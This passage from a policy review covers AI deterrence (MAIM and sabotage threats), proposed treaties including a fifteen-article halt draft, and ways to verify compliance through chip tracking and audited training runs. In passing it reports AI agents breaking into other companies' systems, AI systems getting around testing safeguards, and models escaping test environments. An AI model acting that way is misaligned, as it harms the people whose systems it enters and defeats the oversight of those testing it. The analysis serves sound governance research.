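Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The threat would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, above all fully automated research, and force it to spend money on protection. If it carried on anyway, other states would know how determined it was. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race, which is much less than the name "mutual assured malfunction" implies.

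### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr and his colleagues think neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached ASI first might also be able to block an attack meant to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development depends on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and that protecting both would take a lot of time and effort and make a developer less competitive. They are probably right about the next few years, but their argument gets weaker as engineers learn to divide training between sites.

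A government must also convince its rival that it is willing to carry out its threat. Nuclear threats can deter even when they are doubtful, because even a small chance of losing several cities frightens most leaders. A doubtful threat of sabotage would not frighten most leaders, because they would risk losing only some months of research. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might assume that a Chinese threat was a bluff.

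Covert sabotage is the most believable part of the threat because it is cheap and easy to deny, but it is a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, and also that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line. An attack can't easily send that message if its source is hidden. A lab may blame its own software for a failed training run, and because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, a government could mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

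Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing, but they warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if better security makes labs very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Where the line is

In 2025, Hendrycks proposed that the trigger for sabotage be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, leaving almost no margin for error. He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

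AI companies can approach that line gradually. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research by August 2026. A rival that had drawn its line at "fully automated" would have to decide whether 60% was a warning or 90% was close enough, using numbers that Anthropic's models helped to produce. Abecassis asked in 2025 why states weren't already going beyond export controls and threatening sabotage to slow AI, a question that is more pertinent now.

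Supporters reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Mueller notes that a precise threshold can even encourage a rival to do everything just short of it.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence holds up to a point. Vague threats can work when both sides understand what kind of act is forbidden, such as taking down a power grid. Forbidden AI work is harder to recognise. A lab might train a better programming model, as it did last year, and that model may turn out to be better at AI research too. A rival might see this as a deliberate step towards ASI, while the lab saw the model as an ordinary product.

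Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced MAIM, proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when the threat applies. He thinks states might have to threaten something else to get inspectors in, which would look a lot like blackmail. A less coercive option is for both countries to trade access, since each wants to see the other's labs.

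### Keeping the retaliation limited

Nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major war with each other, and fear of one might keep a conflict over AI from escalating. Ukraine has struck targets deep inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, so an attack on a nuclear power's territory need not end in catastrophe. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, whereas a Chinese attack on an American data centre in peacetime would put the US president under enormous pressure to retaliate, perhaps against a more valuable target.

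Responding in kind might not deter the attacker either. Mueller and his colleagues compare the situation to chess, where a losing player may happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If China's AI programme were behind, it might accept losing its own data centres in exchange for destroying America's. Washington would then have to threaten something other than Chinese AI, and the conflict would already have spread beyond AI.

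Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost paranoidly. Rendall and colleagues share Mueller's worry that even unfounded fears of a first strike could lead to one. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger rather than MAIM, and say that agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. That seems right if a conflict is coming anyway, but otherwise a public doctrine of sabotage could help to start one.

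Delaney gives a roughly 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops ASI. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will respond strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the prediction holds, so Delaney takes the idea seriously but thinks it will probably not work out that way. The numbers are guesses, and lowering each by ten percentage points would cut the result to 15%.

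### Resilience and reassurance instead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. He wants both countries to protect their AI industries, stay roughly equal in AI, and prepare their societies for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents. He expects ASI to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country total power. Uneven progress fits the evidence from 2026, when models that could solve research-level mathematics still struggled to judge research proposals. The recent acceleration in AI research makes gradual progress less certain.

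Two of his colleagues at RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose a similar plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that rivals have less reason to try one and American progress can continue. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage a significant gap, and suggests committing in advance to responses such as sanctions. If the United States followed this advice, it would be trying to deter the attacks that MAIM depends on.

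Protection alone won't calm a rival that fears for its survival. Such a rival fears what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive advantage in AI to destroy it as an independent state. As one possible reassurance, Delaney mentions that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would constrain itself so tightly, and China would need some way to verify that it had.

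### Giving more countries a switch

MAIM is mainly a plan for two superpowers. A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would spread the power to stop dangerous projects among many countries. Members would concentrate most frontier compute in a few remote, closely monitored sites run by an international organisation. If a project broke the rules, the organisation could restrict the offender's access to models and then to chips. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could also trigger remote off-switches without the organisation's approval. As a last resort, states with the military means could still act alone, including against the organisation itself.

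France, Britain and other European countries would start the coalition and announce roughly what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. They would also strengthen their nuclear forces, so that a country with better AI couldn't disarm them. The proposal's author describes the announcements as warnings rather than threats, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

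The plan would give countries without frontier labs real influence, which MAIM doesn't. A low voting threshold would also stop a large group of states from protecting a dangerous project. But in a group of 20, six governments could shut down everyone's most valuable computers, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel. The United States, which has far more compute than anyone else, would give up the most. It probably wouldn't agree unless it was already badly frightened, and a warning from Paris about possible attacks on American data centres might make it less willing.

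### A route to a treaty or a substitute for one

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as preparation for agreements that states can enforce. They argue that wary governments won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. Spying and the threat of sabotage are crude ways to do both, and rivals would have a reason to replace them with inspections, which are more accurate and less likely to start a war. On this view, MAIM pushes states towards a treaty, much as the danger of nuclear war pushed the superpowers towards arms control.

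The simplest form of MAIM can also replace a treaty, since it needs only spies, cyber forces and a believable threat. That appeals to people who think Washington and Beijing will never sign anything that limits AI. In the version Delaney describes, the two countries would keep improving their AI slowly and at a similar pace under a continuing threat of sabotage, without either having to promise to stop.

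Abecassis would set the threshold for threatening sabotage much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can monitor those far more easily than they can judge whether AI is doing its own research. But states would have to forgo advanced AI and some of its benefits for a time, so the two sides would be enforcing something very close to a halt.

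## Treaties that would halt or limit development

If states enforced something close to a halt by threatening sabotage, as Abecassis suggests, they would still have to tell each other what was forbidden. A treaty would put that in writing. The proposals so far follow three basic designs:

- Red lines ban particular uses or behaviours of AI, such as control over nuclear launches, and leave the rest of AI development alone.
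- A conditional treaty lets development continue until AI reaches an agreed level of danger, and then limits it.
- A halt agreement stops work on more capable AI straight away, until the parties agree that it is safe to resume.

### Red lines

Three nonprofits launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and former presidents of Colombia and Ireland. Other signatories include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and the Chinese lab Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

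The Global Call for AI Red Lines is easier to sign than a call for specific bans because it lets negotiators decide what to prohibit. The organisers only give examples, such as AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that passes itself off as human, and the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Whether Zhipu's release of an open-weight model with strong hacking skills would fall under the last of these depends on wording that nobody has negotiated.

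The organisers point out that some red lines already exist. One is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi about nuclear weapons. Another is the rule against social scoring and mass surveillance that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. But the UNESCO text isn't binding, and China adopted it while running one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

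A ban on a particular use of AI means the same thing however capable AI is. States could therefore agree to such a ban without deciding whether anyone had built AI that outperforms people at most tasks, but the ban would not stop anyone from building it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons may be the closest to formal negotiation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026), ministers and UN officials at a New York forum urged states to start negotiating a binding agreement that November.

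Some governments also want controls on frontier models themselves. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, counts 22 countries behind it, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 plus the European Commission. The call's supporters want mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body. Governments would still have to decide which test results should stop a model's release. In November the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Global Call's deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not reached the kind of agreement it asked for.

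### Limits that wait for a trigger

The Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory has proposed a treaty that would restrict development only once AI became too dangerous. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in *Science*. A government or company makes such a commitment in advance, and it takes effect if a frontier model shows an agreed dangerous ability. The treaty would need at least the United States and China as members.

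*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty that would apply above a set amount of training compute. Developers above that threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

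Governments that disagree about how close the danger is could sign the same conditional treaty, because one that considers the danger remote would expect the treaty's restrictions never to apply. The treaty would also be in place before anyone needed it. The Observatory worries that another breakthrough as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, could bring AGI within a few months of training. Diplomats could hardly negotiate a treaty from scratch in that time.

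Deciding who declares that the trigger has been reached, and on what evidence, would be the main difficulty because capability tests are easy to dispute. China doesn't belong to the existing network of safety institutes, so it would have to join or accept other countries' verdict on its labs. Setting the trigger's level is also difficult, since a single new model might jump past a high trigger and a low one would turn the treaty into a halt. A trigger set at the point where AI leads a quarter of a top lab's research would already have taken effect, according to Anthropic's own estimate for August 2026.

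Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments must also control who runs it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause once stopping had become expensive, which supports their worry about waiting. Unlike Anthropic's promise, a treaty would at least hold back the signatories' rivals too.

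### Calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a much shorter demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support. The statement has collected more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

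The signatories include Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Their support shows that the idea appeals across political lines, but they might not all accept the same treaty. The statement doesn't explain how to recognise superintelligence before someone builds it, who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how states would check each other's compliance.

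In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An American law could stop the labs that currently lead, but Chinese labs could carry on.

### A draft treaty in fifteen articles

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to show what a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) might require. They regard the numbers in the draft as best guesses. In Article I, states promise not to build ASI or do anything that brings it materially closer. Article II defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition, so the draft presumes that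 any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at ASI. Inspectors would therefore not have to argue about how capable a model was.

Under Article III, an Executive Council decides policy by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body that coordinates inspections and updates the limits. The head of that body can change a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could take part through a separate arrangement, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

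Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the run uses only approved techniques. Smaller runs need no permission. Companies can keep running existing models but can't give any of them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The technical body can make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving cars and other work it considers safe.

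Article V gives states 120 days to move to monitored sites any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Article VI requires inspectors to track new chips from the factory onwards and lets the council cap yearly production. Article VII sets out how inspectors would check what the chips are doing. Article X covers intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspected sites.

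Article VIII's limits on research are probably the most unusual part of the treaty. They cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Researchers could still work on narrower systems, such as those for drug discovery. Under Article IX, each state would punish violations at home.

American law on nuclear secrets offers a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. No court has settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine, in 1979. Scher and colleagues also mention a gentler method from the 1990s, when an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they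 wouldn't sell their skills.

Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country still seemed to be working towards ASI, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII authorises sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, whether or not the target country has signed. The attacker must publicly state its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members promise not to retaliate.

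The draft keeps much of the threat behind MAIM but adds shared rules about when to use it. Its legal basis is doubtful, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. Countries that haven't signed have also made no promise to refrain from retaliating.

The draft treaty would let a state leave after 12 months' notice, but only if it surrendered or disabled its larger groups of chips. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a determined government would leave without doing so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

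### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them working at half that speed perform 8 × 10¹⁵ a second between them. Dividing the size of a training run by that figure gives the time it would take:

| Training run | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval | About two weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP on an existing model | Anything larger is banned | About five months |
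| 10²⁴ FLOP | Anything larger is banned | About four years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | Banned | About 2,000 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate times that are half as long because they assume developers use a less precise number format, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

The limit of 16 chips outside a monitored site works well for enforcing the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because 16 chips would have to run without a break for four years to reach that threshold, and by then other chips would be much better. It works poorly for enforcing the approval limit of 10²² FLOP, which the same chips could pass undetected in two weeks. The draft allows this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

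Further training of existing models is a more serious gap. Sixteen hidden chips could exceed the limit in about five months, and their owner could start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is close to the frontier. The draft also caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, which makes it harder to retrain the largest models. But developers can instead adjust a small fraction of a model's weights, which takes much less memory.

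Someone could also link several small clusters. If linking didn't slow them down, 16 of them, with chips worth about $8 million, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. The draft treats linked clusters as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to find the link.

Better algorithms weaken both the FLOP limits and the chip limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve as much as one of 10²⁴ today, so the permitted two-week run on 16 H100s could produce a model that would now be illegal to train. Regulators could lower the limits, but then they would have to find ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually monitor home computers.

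The main reason for restricting research is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to develop advanced AI. Progress would presumably slow if most AI researchers stopped, but one person can have an important idea. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft treaty's limits are strict by current standards. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for training. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Grok 4 took 500 times the limit. The EU's compute threshold, which brings extra duties but no ban, is ten times the draft's.

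### How large the danger would have to be

The case for a halt depends on the danger being very large. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

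These are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record of similar predictions. Most respondents gave a figure below 10%. But a government could favor limits on development without believing that disaster is likely. People accept strict rules for nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people than such a disaster.

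However large the danger, a halt is worthwhile only if it greatly reduces it. Scher and colleagues say a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states, so someone who doubts that AI will escape human control might still support one. But a government worried mainly about unemployment or misuse could try much less drastic measures first.

### Getting everyone to stop

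The draft estimates that an American pause would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. Scher and colleagues think the two governments could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join if both were frightened enough.

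That may be right, because outsiders depend on a few suppliers for their chips. It is harder to believe that both governments will become frightened enough. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. The day after the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, according to Aguirre, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Even Amodei, who wants slower development, opposes a complete pause.

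The draft therefore includes a possible series of smaller steps. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that, and then adopt the full agreement. The hotline agreed in September 2026 is one part of the second step. The two governments have made no joint promise about AI cyberattacks, and neither tells the other about its labs' training runs in advance.

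Waiting makes a halt harder. If AI chip sales have grown steadily at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold in AI chips was sold in the past 12 months. Inspectors would now have far more hardware to account for than when Scher and colleagues published their draft.

The draft also assumes that governments can safely let companies run existing models. In August 2025, those models didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. The evidence from Anthropic in 2026 makes that assumption doubtful. If today's models can improve algorithms, a halt that leaves them running might not stop progress, and inspectors would have to examine what users ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this problem would require more invasive controls.

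### Secret projects and open breakouts

A government might sign the treaty and then cheat. The draft relies on spies, inspectors and whistleblowers to find secret projects, and Scher and colleagues don't promise that these methods would succeed. In a talk about the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. A leader who suspected a hidden project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to race.

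An open breach could be just as dangerous because it would be so fast. The largest training run the draft allows would take about half an hour on Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take ten days. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Inspectors already on site could raise the alarm immediately, but other governments might have only days to decide whether to attack.

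Destroying the chips would give them much more time, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI. They concede that this may not be the right balance between safety and political appeal.

### What the extra time would be for

During a halt, researchers would try to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues argue that training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret well, so developers can't simply write the right goals into a model or see which goals it has. Developers have also failed at easier tasks, such as making models immune to prompts that get around their safeguards.

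More time should help researchers, though perhaps not in proportion to the length of a pause. They learn about dangerous behaviour partly by studying models that show it, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. This objection is weaker at the end of 2026, when researchers could spend years studying models that have already broken out of their test environments. But even if they solved the problems with those models, they might still be unprepared for ASI.

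Some labs hope that AI will do the alignment research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may already be misaligned and give bad advice. In the *TASTE* results, leading models were worse than experts at choosing between safety proposals, which supports the first concern. But models have improved quickly in other fields, so this weakness may not last for the decades a halt could take.

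### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Investors value OpenAI at a reported $1.4 trillion because of the models they expect it to sell in the future.

During a halt, companies could keep using current AI, which most haven't yet learned to use well. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, the first years of a halt would cost less than the labs' valuations suggest. The cost would grow as people ran out of new uses for existing models.

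Whether a halt would save lives depends partly on how much one expects AI to improve medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a halt that delayed it by 20 years would lead to 60 million additional deaths, equal to 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. By this measure, the halt would save lives overall if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9%. If better AI would prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 points, which is most of a 10% risk.

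The calculation favours development because it leaves out future generations and assumes that the medical benefits would begin at once. But it shows why two people who both put the chance of extinction at 10% can disagree about a halt. One may expect AI to cure most diseases soon, or doubt that 20 years would make ASI much safer.

Another reply is that society should build better defences instead. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Even if defences eventually catch up, attackers may have better tools at first. Better defences would be useful even with a treaty, though, because a halt would leave millions of people with models that can already help hackers.

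### Two governments with a veto

A halt would give its enforcers broad powers to track chips, approve research and question scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but consider ASI the greater threat to freedom. They argue that if someone built ASI that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and joint control as safeguards against government abuse.

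Those safeguards are weakest for countries other than the United States and China. The Executive Council can amend the treaty once its members agree, so the United States and China could change other countries' obligations without their consent. India or France could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Admitting them would make the treaty fairer, but would also give each of them a veto.

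The two vetoes would also make it hard to punish the most powerful members. If inspectors caught an American lab cheating, the council could not formally find a violation unless the United States agreed. If the United States refused, China would have to rely on its own sanctions or sabotage, much as it would without a treaty.

### Starting again

Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on ASI. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build ASI. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions and set no end date. Since the council decides by consensus, either country could keep the halt in place indefinitely, even if scientists were satisfied.

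Another danger is that progress held back for years would arrive all at once. If the council simply removed the limits, the largest permitted training run could grow 500-fold, to the size of Grok 4, within days. Algorithmic improvements that researchers had found but not used would make the jump larger. Researchers would have had no chance to test their methods on models of intermediate ability.

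The draft reduces this risk by restricting chip and algorithm research and allowing a cap on chip production, but existing chips would remain. The council could instead raise the limit gradually. If the limit doubled every six months, it would reach the size of Grok 4 in about four and a half years, and researchers could stop to examine the models at each step. The two governments would have to keep cooperating throughout that period, when each would have the most to gain by moving first.

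## How compliance could be checked

If the United States and China raised a limit on AI training every six months, each would have to check at every step that the other was still below it. This checking, called verification, affects whether governments sign an agreement as well as whether they cheat, because a state that can't tell what its rival is doing has little reason to hold back its own labs.

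A government checking on another has four questions to answer:

1. Where are the AI chips?
2. What are they doing?
3. Is the owner's account of that work true?
4. Has anyone left chips or work out of the account?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task in much the same way and point out that a cheat will look for the weakest part of the verification system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 95% chance of catching forbidden training at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. A sensible cheat would use a hidden centre, so the chance of catching it would be 30%, and better equipment at the declared centre wouldn't help. Three independent ways of finding hidden centres, each with a 30% chance of success, would raise the figure to 66%.

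For this reason Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could answer all four questions by itself, but a determined state could probably get around the equipment-based layers. The plan covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and might miss anything smaller.

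### Counting the chips

The simplest way to check where chips are is to inspect the data centres that hold them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips in each data centre and set up cameras to check that none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and don't provide continuous monitoring.

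New chips are easier to track than old ones because almost all of them pass through a few factories. Inspectors could record each chip as it left TSMC and enter its owner and location in a registry, which the owner would have to update whenever the chip moved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this would work even under a treaty with very low limits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because they would only have to close a few factories.

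Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think that chips would need better security before a rival government could rely on this.

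American export controls give companies a reason to develop some of these methods without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspections, which are fairly well established, and a newer idea, in which authorities ask a buyer to return particular chips at short notice. A buyer who had secretly resold them would struggle to comply. The same methods could later help check compliance with an international agreement.

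The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips probably have many owners, but a state that joined a treaty would rely on its rival to declare them.

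### What shows from outside

A government's ability to detect a training run without help depends mainly on the run's size. An H100 chip performing 5 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second completes about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so a 10²⁴ FLOP run of that length needs about 770 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they draw about 1 megawatt. The table compares this with a run the size of Grok 4's.

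| | Limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Duration | 30 days | 100 days |
| H100s needed | about 770 | about 116,000 |
| Power | about 1 megawatt | about 160 megawatts |

A site that draws 160 megawatts uses as much electricity as about 130,000 American homes. It needs its own substation and rows of large cooling towers, which a satellite can photograph. A 1-megawatt site can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

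Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s using their rounded figure for power use. The estimate rests on one analysis of public images, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have sharper images and other sources. But a concealed site would be harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

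Electricity records have the same problem. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. But an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use that much power.

Governments could rely heavily on satellites and power records to enforce a treaty that banned only training runs as large as Grok 4's. Those sources would not be enough to enforce the lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, because governments would have to know where nearly all the AI chips were, including the ones sold before anyone kept a registry.

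### What a known data centre is doing

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to learn what it is used for. Training requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, because each update to the weights depends on results from all the chips. A chip answering users' questions needs to communicate only with the few others that hold parts of the same model.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the text exchanged in ordinary use but not the updates needed for a large training run. Existing technology would need only minor changes, and inspectors would never have to read the company's code. The approach suits older kinds of training better than reinforcement learning, which consists largely of a model generating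 answers and so looks more like ordinary use.

Training an AI model and using it draw power in different patterns, which power meters can record. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably tell the two apart if a government was trying to disguise one as the other.

The most detailed records would come from the chips. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could log the chip's work and sign the log. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced related features, mainly to protect customers' data. But each government would have to trust a chip that its rival might have designed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

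Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in devices outside the chip. A network tap, for example, copies the data passing through a cable. It doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could build taps together in an older factory and take some of the finished taps apart to inspect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would be evidence of how the owner used the chips, but someone would still have to compare them with what the owner declared and look for clusters that had no taps.

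### Checking the account by repeating part of it

Much of the field builds on a proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would record each training run in enough detail to show how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly gather a large number.

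Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run. They would pick a stretch at random, start from the weights saved at its beginning, apply the declared code and data, and see whether they ended up with the weights saved at its end. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 at random would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. Two runs of the same code and data can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and add them in varying order, so inspectors would need to know how large a difference this could cause.

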